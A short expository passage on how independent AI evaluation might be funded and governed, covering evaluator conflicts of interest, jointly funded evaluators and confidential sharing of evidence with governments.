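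Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, or set standards for what evaluators should see and how they should report it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. An evaluator that depends on a developer's money might hesitate to publish a damaging finding. Several governments could instead fund one evaluator together, which would probably cost each of them less than a national institute, but the evaluator would still need developers' permission to work inside their companies.

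Governments would also learn more if the companies let evaluators show them, in confidence, the evidence removed from the public report. This would bring back some of the secrecy problems that publishing avoids, but every government could still read the conclusions.
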